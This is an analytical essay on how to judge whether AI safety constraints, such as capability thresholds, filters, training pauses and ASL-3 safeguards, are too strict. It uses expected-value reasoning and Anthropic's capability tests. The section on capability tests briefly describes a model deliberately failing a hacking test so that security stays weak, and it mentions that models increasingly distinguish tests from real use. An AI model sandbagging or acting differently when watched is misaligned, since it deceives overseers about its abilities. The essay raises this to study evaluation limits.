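# Whether Early AI Safety Constraints Are Too Conservative, and How to Tell

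## What makes a safety constraint too strict

In May 2025 Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had designed these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to keep people from stealing a model or using it to build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests put the model below the danger threshold. Nine months later the company still had no firm answer for its newer models. Anthropic (2026) reported that these models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic calls this state the "zone of ambiguity".

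Any safety constraint on AI, meaning a rule or measure that limits the training, release or use of an AI system for safety's sake, raises the question of whether it is too strict. Developers impose some constraints on themselves and governments impose others by law, often before anyone has shown that the systems are dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report also notes that several developers, including Anthropic, added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons.

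A constraint is too conservative if, given its costs, it is stricter than the evidence available at the time justified. Those costs can be large. A filter may refuse a biologist's legitimate question, and a delay keeps a useful model from everyone who would have used it. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, recalls being told that a start-up of thirty people might have to halt its research and assign its whole staff to security.

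### Five kinds of constraint

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company declared in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold. It said it based this judgement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

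A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, even if no one has tested what the model can do.

In a training pause, a developer stops or postpones training a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and its alignment work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

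In a staged or restricted release, a developer gives out a model in steps or only to some users, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. A filter on answers blocks certain exchanges with a model that is otherwise open to all. For the filter in its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic trained separate classifiers to check what users type and what the model replies, and to intervene when the exchange touches a narrow class of weapons knowledge. The company concedes that these classifiers will sometimes stop a harmless question. When a critic challenged Anthropic's record, Amodei listed cautious choices that included very aggressive biology filtering and the delayed release of the company's Mythos model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices cost the company a good deal.

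Safety constraints differ in the evidence they leave about whether they are too strict. A filter produces a record of blocked questions, which reviewers can sort into harmful and harmless. A compute threshold produces a list of models that researchers can test. A postponed training run leaves no model to test, so nobody can find out whether it would have been dangerous.

### The if-then form

Since 2023 most leading developers have written their constraints as if-then commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, developed an early version called a "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says the developer should specify which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections would make it safe again, which tests would give early warning, and what it will do if the danger arrives before the protections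 are ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect the month Opus 4 was released, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, and added that risk governance should be "proportional".

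People often call such a promise an "if-then commitment". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, in which a model with capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and the developer delays release or development until it does. In the paper's main example, the capability is coaching a malicious person to a substantial chance of success, say above 10 per cent, in making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not even keep the model.

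At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies began pledging to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, eight of which had not published the framework they had promised. By late 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

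Part of the appeal of a conditional safety policy is that people who disagree about the danger can sign it. Painter, METR's policy director, tells sceptics that if the dangerous capabilities are far off or imaginary, the conditions are never met and the policy requires nothing. This is a good argument, but it depends on tests that can show a model lacks those capabilities. Most tests are easier than the dangerous task itself, because nobody will run a trial in which volunteers build a real weapon. A model that fails an easy test is therefore probably far from dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be close. Developers therefore leave a buffer and act when a model seems near the threshold. Anthropic's policy went further and required the stricter safeguards whenever the company had *not yet determined* that a model was far enough below it.

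The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes rules that respond to new evidence of risk from rules that require a developer to supply evidence of safety before release. An if-then commitment starts out as the first kind. Once models pass the easy tests, a clause like Anthropic's makes it work like the second, and a harmless model that is good at biology will trigger it. A sceptic who accepted the policy on Painter's terms would have some reason to feel misled but little reason to be surprised. METR warned in 2023 that nobody might manage to build tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms, and the Carnegie paper expressed doubt that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous capability.

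### Three questions that people run together

People who call a safety constraint "too strict" may mean that it was unreasonable given what people knew when they adopted it, or that the danger turned out not to exist. They may also mean that it was badly designed, either because the trigger was in the wrong place or because the trigger was fine but the response to it was excessive.

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at chemistry. Tests can't show whether it would help an amateur make a poison, and the specialists the developer consults put the chance at 5 per cent. If it would, they expect $200 million of harm without safeguards. The expected harm is therefore 0.05 × $200 million, or $10 million. A filter would prevent four-fifths of that harm, or $8 million, and would cost $2 million, including the cost of annoying customers, so the developer installs it. A year later, a careful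 trial shows that amateurs do no better with the model than with a search engine.

Installing the filter was the right decision, even though it turned out to be unnecessary. If the specialists' estimate was sound, about nineteen in twenty such filters will be unnecessary. Twenty filters cost $40 million, and the one that is needed saves $160 million.

If the evidence had instead put the chance at 0.5 per cent, the filter would have cost $2 million and removed only $0.8 million of expected harm. It would then have been over-conservative, even if the trial later showed that the model was dangerous and the developer had been lucky to use the filter.

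In the 5 per cent case, if the developer withholds the model altogether, this removes the full $10 million of expected harm but costs, say, $12 million in lost use. The trigger is the same as before and just as sound, but the response is too strict because it costs more than the expected harm it removes.

Real developers rarely have such numbers, or at least rarely publish them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects similar complaints, including that reasonable observers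 could disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to fix this by deriving common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm. For automated AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders have no standard for judging whether a constraint is too strict or too lax.

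People also disagree about how much evidence a reasonable constraint needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that the tobacco industry exploited such standards in the 1960s, as did the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s. The invented case supports acting without proof, since the developer was right to act on a 5 per cent chance, but it doesn't show that any chance, however small, is enough.

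A related worry is that people move the standard when models reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what triggers for a pause people would have written in 2020, and suggests deceptive or misaligned behaviour as one. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met such conditions without the pause that should have followed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in 2020 could have picked poor triggers, and learning that a trigger was poor is a good reason to drop it. But the exercise is a useful check on anyone who decides that the standard was wrong each time a model reaches it.

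The distinction between a constraint's trigger and its response matters most when someone wants to revise the constraint. Some triggers are deliberately early. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises a margin of safety, such as a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. A threshold set that early can be expected to catch some harmless models, so finding a few does not show that it is misplaced, provided the response is not too burdensome. Anthropic judged that it had carried out ASL-3 at reasonable cost, which makes an early trigger for it much easier to defend than one that leads to an indefinite pause.

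A capability can warrant one response but not another. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, a risk might be serious enough to justify tighter security and filters on a company's private model, but not serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It is often hard for outsiders to separate a company's risk threshold from its response because, as the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* observes, many companies leave the threshold implicit in the response they choose.

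### When nothing bad happens

A year without a disaster does not show whether a constraint was needed. Critics will conclude that it was unnecessary and defenders that it worked, but the outcome is consistent with both views and with two others.

A safety constraint may be too strict because the danger it was meant to prevent never existed. Evidence for this has to come from testing the model with the constraint off, since a year of use with it on provides little evidence of what the model could do without it. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine and textbooks, then compare how far each group gets. Researchers can't ask participants to do the harmful task itself, so they have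 to use a harmless substitute.

A lack of observed harm may also mean that the constraint worked. Evidence that the model gives uplift to attackers is not enough to show this, because a model can be dangerous even if nobody tries to misuse it. There must also be evidence that people tried and that the constraint stopped them. This could come from logs of blocked requests, hired attackers' attempts to get past the filter, and what happened with similar models that lacked the constraint. Counts of blocked requests can overstate the constraint's effect, because they include harmless questions blocked by mistake and requests from people who would have failed anyway.

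A third possibility is that the danger is still to come. Rare events can stay absent for years by chance. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, ten years will pass without one about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). The chance may also rise while the model stays the same because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, people find new methods of attack and build better tools around existing models. The relevant evidence is then about trends and forecasts. Anthropic's declaration about its research threshold was a judgement of this kind, and no test of a current model could have refuted it. This is also a weakness, because a defender of a constraint can always say that the danger is a year away. A forecast should include a date or a measurable sign, because otherwise no number of quiet years could count against it.

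Finally, the harm may have happened without anyone noticing. For example, a thief who copies a model's parameters leaves the original in place. Bengio and colleagues report that fraud, blackmail and fake intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how serious they are remain scarce. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer's own checks can miss a dangerous ability. More of the usual capability tests will not show whether harm has gone unnoticed. That requires people whose job is to look for harm through incident reports, security audits and monitoring of real use. The more thoroughly they search, the stronger the evidence that a year without reported harm was a year without harm.

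## The theory: weighing false alarms against missed dangers

The filter in the chemistry example was worth installing when the chance of danger was 5 per cent and a waste of money when it was 0.5 per cent. At some chance between the two, the developer would have had no reason to prefer either choice. Many arguments about whether a constraint is too strict are about where that threshold lies and whether the evidence puts the chance of danger above or below it.

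### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm it would do with no constraint in place, e the share of that harm that the constraint removes, and C everything the constraint costs. The constraint removes p × e × H of expected harm, so it is worth having when

p · e · H > C

Dividing both sides by e · H gives the break-even probability, C / (e · H). For the filter, that is $2 million / (0.8 × $200 million), or 1.25 per cent.

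The break-even probability falls as the harm grows. Suppose a rule for the most capable models would cost $2 billion and would halve a harm of $1 trillion. The break-even probability is then $2 billion / (0.5 × $1 trillion), which is 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. A government that always imposed such rules at exactly this probability would impose 249 useless rules for every useful one and still break even, because the 250 rules would cost $500 billion and the useful one would save $500 billion.

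Pointing to a government's false alarms therefore doesn't show that it is too cautious. Critics have to show that there are more false alarms than we would expect at the break-even probability. If a thousand such rules had all been false alarms, that would be strong evidence, because the chance of this happening is under 2 per cent if each rule has a 0.4 per cent chance of addressing a real danger. AI governance has far fewer than a thousand cases to count.

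To use the rule, we only need to know whether p is above or below 0.4 per cent. Disagreement among specialists therefore matters only when their estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If they all put the danger somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

### Constraining while the evidence comes in

The calculation so far treats a constraint as a single purchase. Most constraints run for years, though, and researchers learn things in the meantime.

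Suppose people will use a model for two years before something better replaces it. The model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is, releasing it unprotected at any point in those two years causes a loss of 1,000 units. A fully effective constraint causes a loss of 6 units a year, whether or not the model is dangerous. At the end of the first year, a decisive test will show whether it is.

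| Plan | Cost if harmless | Cost if dangerous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Constrain for both years | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Constrain for one year, then test, and lift if clean | 6 | 12 | 6.06 |

Keeping the constraint for both years loses more than it saves. Keeping it for one year and then acting on the test loses 6 for certain and another 6 with a probability of 1 per cent, which is the smallest expected loss of the three plans. The danger and the initial evidence are the same in every row, so imposing the constraint is worthwhile only if the developer will lift it when the test comes back clean.

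Real tests are rarely decisive. Suppose the developer keeps the constraint whenever the result is unclear, as Anthropic has done in its zone of ambiguity. The plan is still better than releasing at once if fewer than about two-thirds of harmless models get an unclear result. It is more sensitive to tests that wrongly clear dangerous models. If tests clear about four in ten of them, the plan is no better than having no constraint.

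### Decisions that cannot be undone

The example assumes that an unprotected release does all its damage even if the developer adds the constraint later. Suppose instead that the loss builds up at 500 a year and that adding the constraint stops it. The developer can then release the model at once and constrain it in the second year if the test finds a danger. The expected loss is 5 in the first year, plus 0.06 for the chance of needing the constraint. The total of 5.06 is less than the expected loss of 6.06 from constraining first. Constraining first therefore makes more sense for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, than for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can withdraw.

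The economists Arrow and Fisher worked out this point for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The owner of a wilderness can leave it alone and still build there next year, but can't restore it after building. If better information about the wilderness's value is coming, preserving it has an extra value that a calculation based on today's averages leaves out, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

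This extra value is usually called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the two-year example, it is 5.94, the difference between constraining for both years regardless of the test result (12) and constraining for one year and then acting on the result (6.06).

Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. For AI, the third condition is the most doubtful. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the owner built anything. Some information about AI does arrive this way, such as results from laboratory trials of an unreleased model. But much of it comes from people using the model, which a strict constraint prevents. A constraint that blocks the research meant to resolve the uncertainty has little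 or no quasi-option value.

The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, like money spent on equipment with only one use. A patient who would have benefited from a delayed medical tool may die before it is released. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason against a constraint as well as for one.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) adds another complication. In its model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption over two periods. Scientists will report on the toxicity before the second period. Should people consume less in the first period because they expect this report?

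There are reasons on both sides. With better information, people can make sacrifices later only if they turn out to need them, which is a reason to learn first and act afterwards. But people who plan to adjust to the news also face more risk in the second period, as judged from today, and cautious people prepare for a larger future risk by cutting back early. Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. If v is the function that turns consumption into well-being, the condition is

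−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left-hand side, prudence, measures how much more a person saves when future income becomes riskier. The right-hand side is twice the usual measure of how much someone dislikes a gamble. For the standard utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, the condition holds only when γ is below 1. Economists often assume a γ of about 2, and at that value the prospect of better science is a reason for *less* precaution today.

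Gollier and colleagues call their condition restrictive but plausible, and find that it barely changes when they add irreversibility to the model. The prospect of more research is therefore not always a valid reason to hold back now. It is a strong reason when a decision can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's parameters. For harms that grow gradually with use, whether it is valid depends on attitudes to risk that supporters of AI constraints rarely state.

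### Four questions to ask of a constraint

Checking whether the probability of harm is below break-even requires estimating that probability from the evidence, a step developers often skip. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm. They warned that this can make the thresholds too restrictive, since malicious people may never get access to the model and society may strengthen its defences.

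A constraint can pass the break-even test and still be too strict, because the test compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose the $2 billion rule, which removes half of the trillion-dollar harm, has an alternative that costs $0.5 billion and removes 45 per cent. The stricter rule costs $1.5 billion more and removes another 5 per cent of the harm, so it is the better choice only if the probability of the danger is above 3 per cent. If the probability is 1 per cent, the stricter rule yields a net benefit of $3 billion and the looser one $4 billion.

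A constraint removes little of the harm if the same ability is freely available elsewhere, however real the danger. If the $2 billion rule removed only 5 per cent of the harm because attackers could download a similar model, its break-even probability would rise from 0.4 to 4 per cent. Several developers have written this idea, known as marginal risk, into their policies as a ground for relaxing constraints. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally favour counting only the increase in risk. But they warn that if each company takes its competitors' expected models as the baseline, each can justify behaving recklessly on the ground that the others will.

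A constraint can raise or lower risk depending on what rivals do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an invented example of two countries that could each race to build superintelligent AI. The risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Your restraint therefore raises the risk by ten percentage points if the rival is rushing, but lowers it by forty if the rival is holding back. Judging whether such a constraint is too strict requires a view of what the other side will do.

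If a developer imposed a constraint until someone had run an uplift trial, for example, a good trial that finds no uplift removes the reason for the constraint. Checking whether the awaited evidence has arrived is easy if the developer wrote down at the start what that evidence would be, and very hard otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for safety audits, in which each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one no longer held. A constraint could have the same kind of clause.

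### Risk thresholds

To apply the first question, people need to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Other industries often write this down as a risk threshold, a direct limit on how likely a given harm may be. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

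In many industries, operators must keep reducing a risk that lies between two such limits until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is deliberately stricter than the break-even rule, because operators must adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than the expected harm it removes. Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter still about large accidents, and require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Someone applying the break-even rule would call these requirements over-conservative, while a regulator would call them a margin of safety. They disagree about how heavily to weigh a disaster, so more evidence about reactors wouldn't settle the question.

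AI developers can't simply copy a limit on acceptable risk from elsewhere. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Koessler and colleagues advise using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk passes the limit. After that it would rely mostly on capability tests, because its risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the limits, and the break-even rule helps explain why. A developer that pays the full $2 billion but would suffer only a hundredth of the trillion-dollar harm has a break-even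 probability of 40 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for society.

### An attempt to calculate expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to carry out the step from abilities to harm. For each way of attacking, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences:

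added harm = Σ (N · P · h with AI − N · P · h without AI)

They then multiply the result by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights.

The cyber calculation covers models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and calculate that public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion. To reduce the added cost to $1 billion, a figure they take from Californian law, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

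These figures are much less certain than they look. The $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the other inputs themselves. The figures also count only what attackers gain, although a model that finds security holes helps defenders too. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled out all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain, so the conclusion that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is fairly robust within the model.

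The calculation doesn't show that restricting access is worthwhile, because it leaves out C, the cost to legitimate users. If that cost were $100 billion a year, the restriction would fail the break-even test even if every number in the model were right. The $1 billion figure is also hard to compare with the model's result, because the law applies it to a single incident and the model produces a yearly total.

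For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical estimate. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. This limits how much a model's good advice can raise the overall chance of success. If an amateur already has an even chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice on planning can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and almost everyone may still fail at the physical work of making and spreading the agent.

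But there are often several routes through a stage. If an amateur has three independent ways to obtain an agent, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent. Laboratory automation may also be weakening the physical barriers. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the difficulty of the later stages as temporary reassurance.

Nobody can check the inputs for sophisticated biological attacks. These attacks have been so rare that N is effectively zero, P has never been observed for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties. Cybercrime, by contrast, leaves a record of attempts, successes and losses, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. Specialists can give careful opinions on each stage of a biological attack, but they have no outcomes to compare those opinions with. No existing test combines coverage of the whole chain,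 room to register improvement and replication by independent groups. Anterola and colleagues describe what would make a threshold usable, with the increase in risk concentrated in the difficult physical stages, but the estimates it needs don't yet exist.

### Objections to the calculation

The objection that this exercise relies on invented probabilities is partly right, and the problem is worst for the largest harms. If someone claims that the harm is $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even probability of the $2 billion rule falls from 0.4 per cent to 0.0004 per cent. No specialist can tell a risk of that size from zero, so anyone willing to name a large enough harm can justify almost any constraint. Companies, by contrast, have an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer can exploit the uncertainty to produce the low estimate it wants,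 and suggest having separate assessors judge separate steps of an attack so that no single assessor controls the result.

But refusing to estimate the probability doesn't avoid the problem. A developer that releases a model acts as if the probability were below break-even, and one that withholds it acts as if it were above. It is better to work out the break-even probability and ask specialists whether they would defend a figure on the opposite side from the one the developer's decision implies. If they can't say, the estimate doesn't settle the matter, and the choice should depend more on whether the decision can be reversed and how soon better evidence will come.

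Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has long argued that precautions against one danger can create or prolong another, so a principle that forbids anything risky would also forbid such precautions. This is a serious objection to the slogan "better safe than sorry", but a much weaker one to the break-even rule, because these risks can be counted in C. Suppose the $2 billion rule also has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a separate trillion-dollar harm, perhaps by leaving the technology to a more reckless country. That adds $1 billion to its expected cost and raises the break-even probability from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent.

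People who propose constraints often leave out these downsides, but Carlsmith, who favours restraint, lists several. International limits on AI may concentrate power in whoever enforces them or let authoritarian governments gain ground, and progress may build up unused during a pause and then arrive all at once. He concludes that the strongest case is for "building the brakes", meaning developing the *ability* to slow down if the evidence warrants it. This has much of the option value of a constraint and may do far less harm than slowing down now.

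The strongest objection to the theory is that governments and companies may never repeal their rules. In the two-year example, the loss from constraining first was 6.06 because the developer lifted the constraint after a clean test. If there were about a 7 per cent chance that the constraint would instead stay in place for nine more years, at a loss of 6 a year, constraining first would have no advantage over releasing at once. Anyone who thinks that safety rules usually remain after the reasons for them have gone should therefore oppose many constraints that would be sensible as temporary measures.

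This can happen without anyone behaving foolishly. Suppose the test never takes place. At the start of the second year, the developer still faces an expected loss of 10 from releasing the model and only 6 from another year of constraint, so renewing the constraint is the right choice. But by the end of that year it will have lost 12 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Its mistake was to start the constraint without making sure that someone would run the test. An expiry date alone doesn't solve this, because the same comparison will justify an extension. The developer also has to pay for the research that would let it decide.

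### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, people tend to argue about who bears the burden of proof. If developers must prove that a model is safe, harmless models will stay constrained when nobody can prove they are safe. If the burden is instead on regulators to prove danger, developers will release some dangerous models that nobody could test well enough.

Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), argue that evidence should guide policy and that governments should also use policy to produce evidence faster. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn against too high a standard of proof, but they also want the first rules to reveal evidence, for example by requiring risks to be documented and disclosed. Much of the difference between the two groups is in which mistake they fear more, a false alarm or a missed danger.

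Carlsmith puts the burden of proof on developers, at least when human survival is at stake. He thinks a company should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear standards. But a lack of evidence can also serve people who want restrictions for their own reasons. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism. An established AI company, for example, might welcome a burden of proof that its smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

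The break-even rule suggests that different constraints need different burdens of proof. In the two-year example, a year of constraint causes a loss of 6 and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the model is dangerous, so constraining an untested model for that year makes sense if the chance of danger is above 0.6 per cent. If the constraint caused a loss of 60 a year, the chance would have to be above 6 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to require little evidence for a filter with few drawbacks and a great deal for withholding a model indefinitely.

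It also matters who can supply the evidence. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious groups and on society's weak points. A developer that could run a decisive test but has chosen not to has little reason to complain that nobody has proved its model dangerous, and a government that keeps its intelligence about attackers secret can't fairly demand that developers prove no attacker would use their models.

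## Capability tests and human trials

To use the break-even rule, a developer must estimate how likely its model is to be dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from capability tests, in which the model answers questions or carries out tasks that resemble part of a harmful project. These tests take days, while a trial with human volunteers can take months, so developers test every important new model but seldom run trials.

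### Why a failed test proves so little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing does not show that it can't, because the testers may have worded the request badly, stopped after too few attempts or left out tools that an attacker would use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can therefore set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They cite a set of exercises in exploiting a common kind of software flaw. In the first published results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo completed 5 per cent of them. After another team built better tools around the same model, it completed 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

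A model might also fail a test on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart describe one that recognises a test of its hacking ability and does badly so that the developer leaves security weak. Extra training can bring out a hidden ability if people can show the model examples of it, but they can't supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

When a model fails a capability test, that is some evidence that it isn't dangerous, and the evidence is stronger if the testers are good. For example, specialists at the developer of the chemistry model put the chance that it is dangerous at 5 per cent, and the filter is worth having if that chance is above 1.25 per cent. Suppose harmless models always fail a test, and good testers would get a dangerous model to pass four times out of five. If the model fails, the chance of danger drops to about 1 per cent and the developer can leave the filter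 off. If sloppier testers would get a dangerous model to pass only half the time, the chance after a failure is about 2.6 per cent, and the filter should stay.

To assess how people could misuse a model, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out its dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, because testers can use versions of the model without safety training and can train it further on dangerous tasks. An amateur with an ordinary account can do neither. But if someone steals the model's parameters, or the developer publishes them, attackers have the same advantages as the testers.

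A passing result can also be misleading. OpenAI found it hard to test a system that could browse the web, since the system might look up an answer instead of working it out. An attacker wouldn't care where the answer came from, but the model provides no uplift if anyone can find the same answer with a search engine.

### When models pass the quick tests

Anthropic calls most of its tests "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly on one, the company concludes that the model is below the danger threshold. A "rule-in" test is much harder and usually involves human volunteers, and a model that does well on it has probably crossed the threshold.

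Rule-out tests are useful only while harmless models fail them. Suppose every dangerous model passes such a test, and models have improved so much that 95 per cent of harmless ones do too. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test, a pass raises that chance to only 5.2 per cent. The developer can no longer use the test to show that the model is safe, and the pass is almost no evidence of danger. Adding more easy tests doesn't help if any competent model passes them all.

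This is how a model enters Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, where company policy required the stricter safeguards even though the model might be harmless.

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic could not place clearly below its threshold for weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measures this help against what those people could have done with the tools available in 2023.

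Anthropic concentrated on biology. In its most direct test, groups of eight to ten volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The internet group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that 5-fold or more would add significant risk.

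Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was therefore below the lower bar of 2.8, and every volunteer's plan contained critical failures. But 2.53 is very close to 2.8 for groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.86.

The measure is also unstable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the public trials of this kind. In one, Anthropic put the uplift from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 2.1, but Deloitte's updated marking scheme later gave 1.53 for that model. In another Anthropic trial, with a different task, the uplift from Opus 4 was 1.82.

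The other tests pointed in several directions:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of multi-step virology tasks | Under 50% rules danger out, over 80% rules it in | 83%, counting the best of five attempts |
| Second set of multi-step virology tasks | The same | 72%, within five attempts |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
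| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about laboratory work | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, which could support an argument that it was safe, but the 83 per cent figure could support the opposite argument. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

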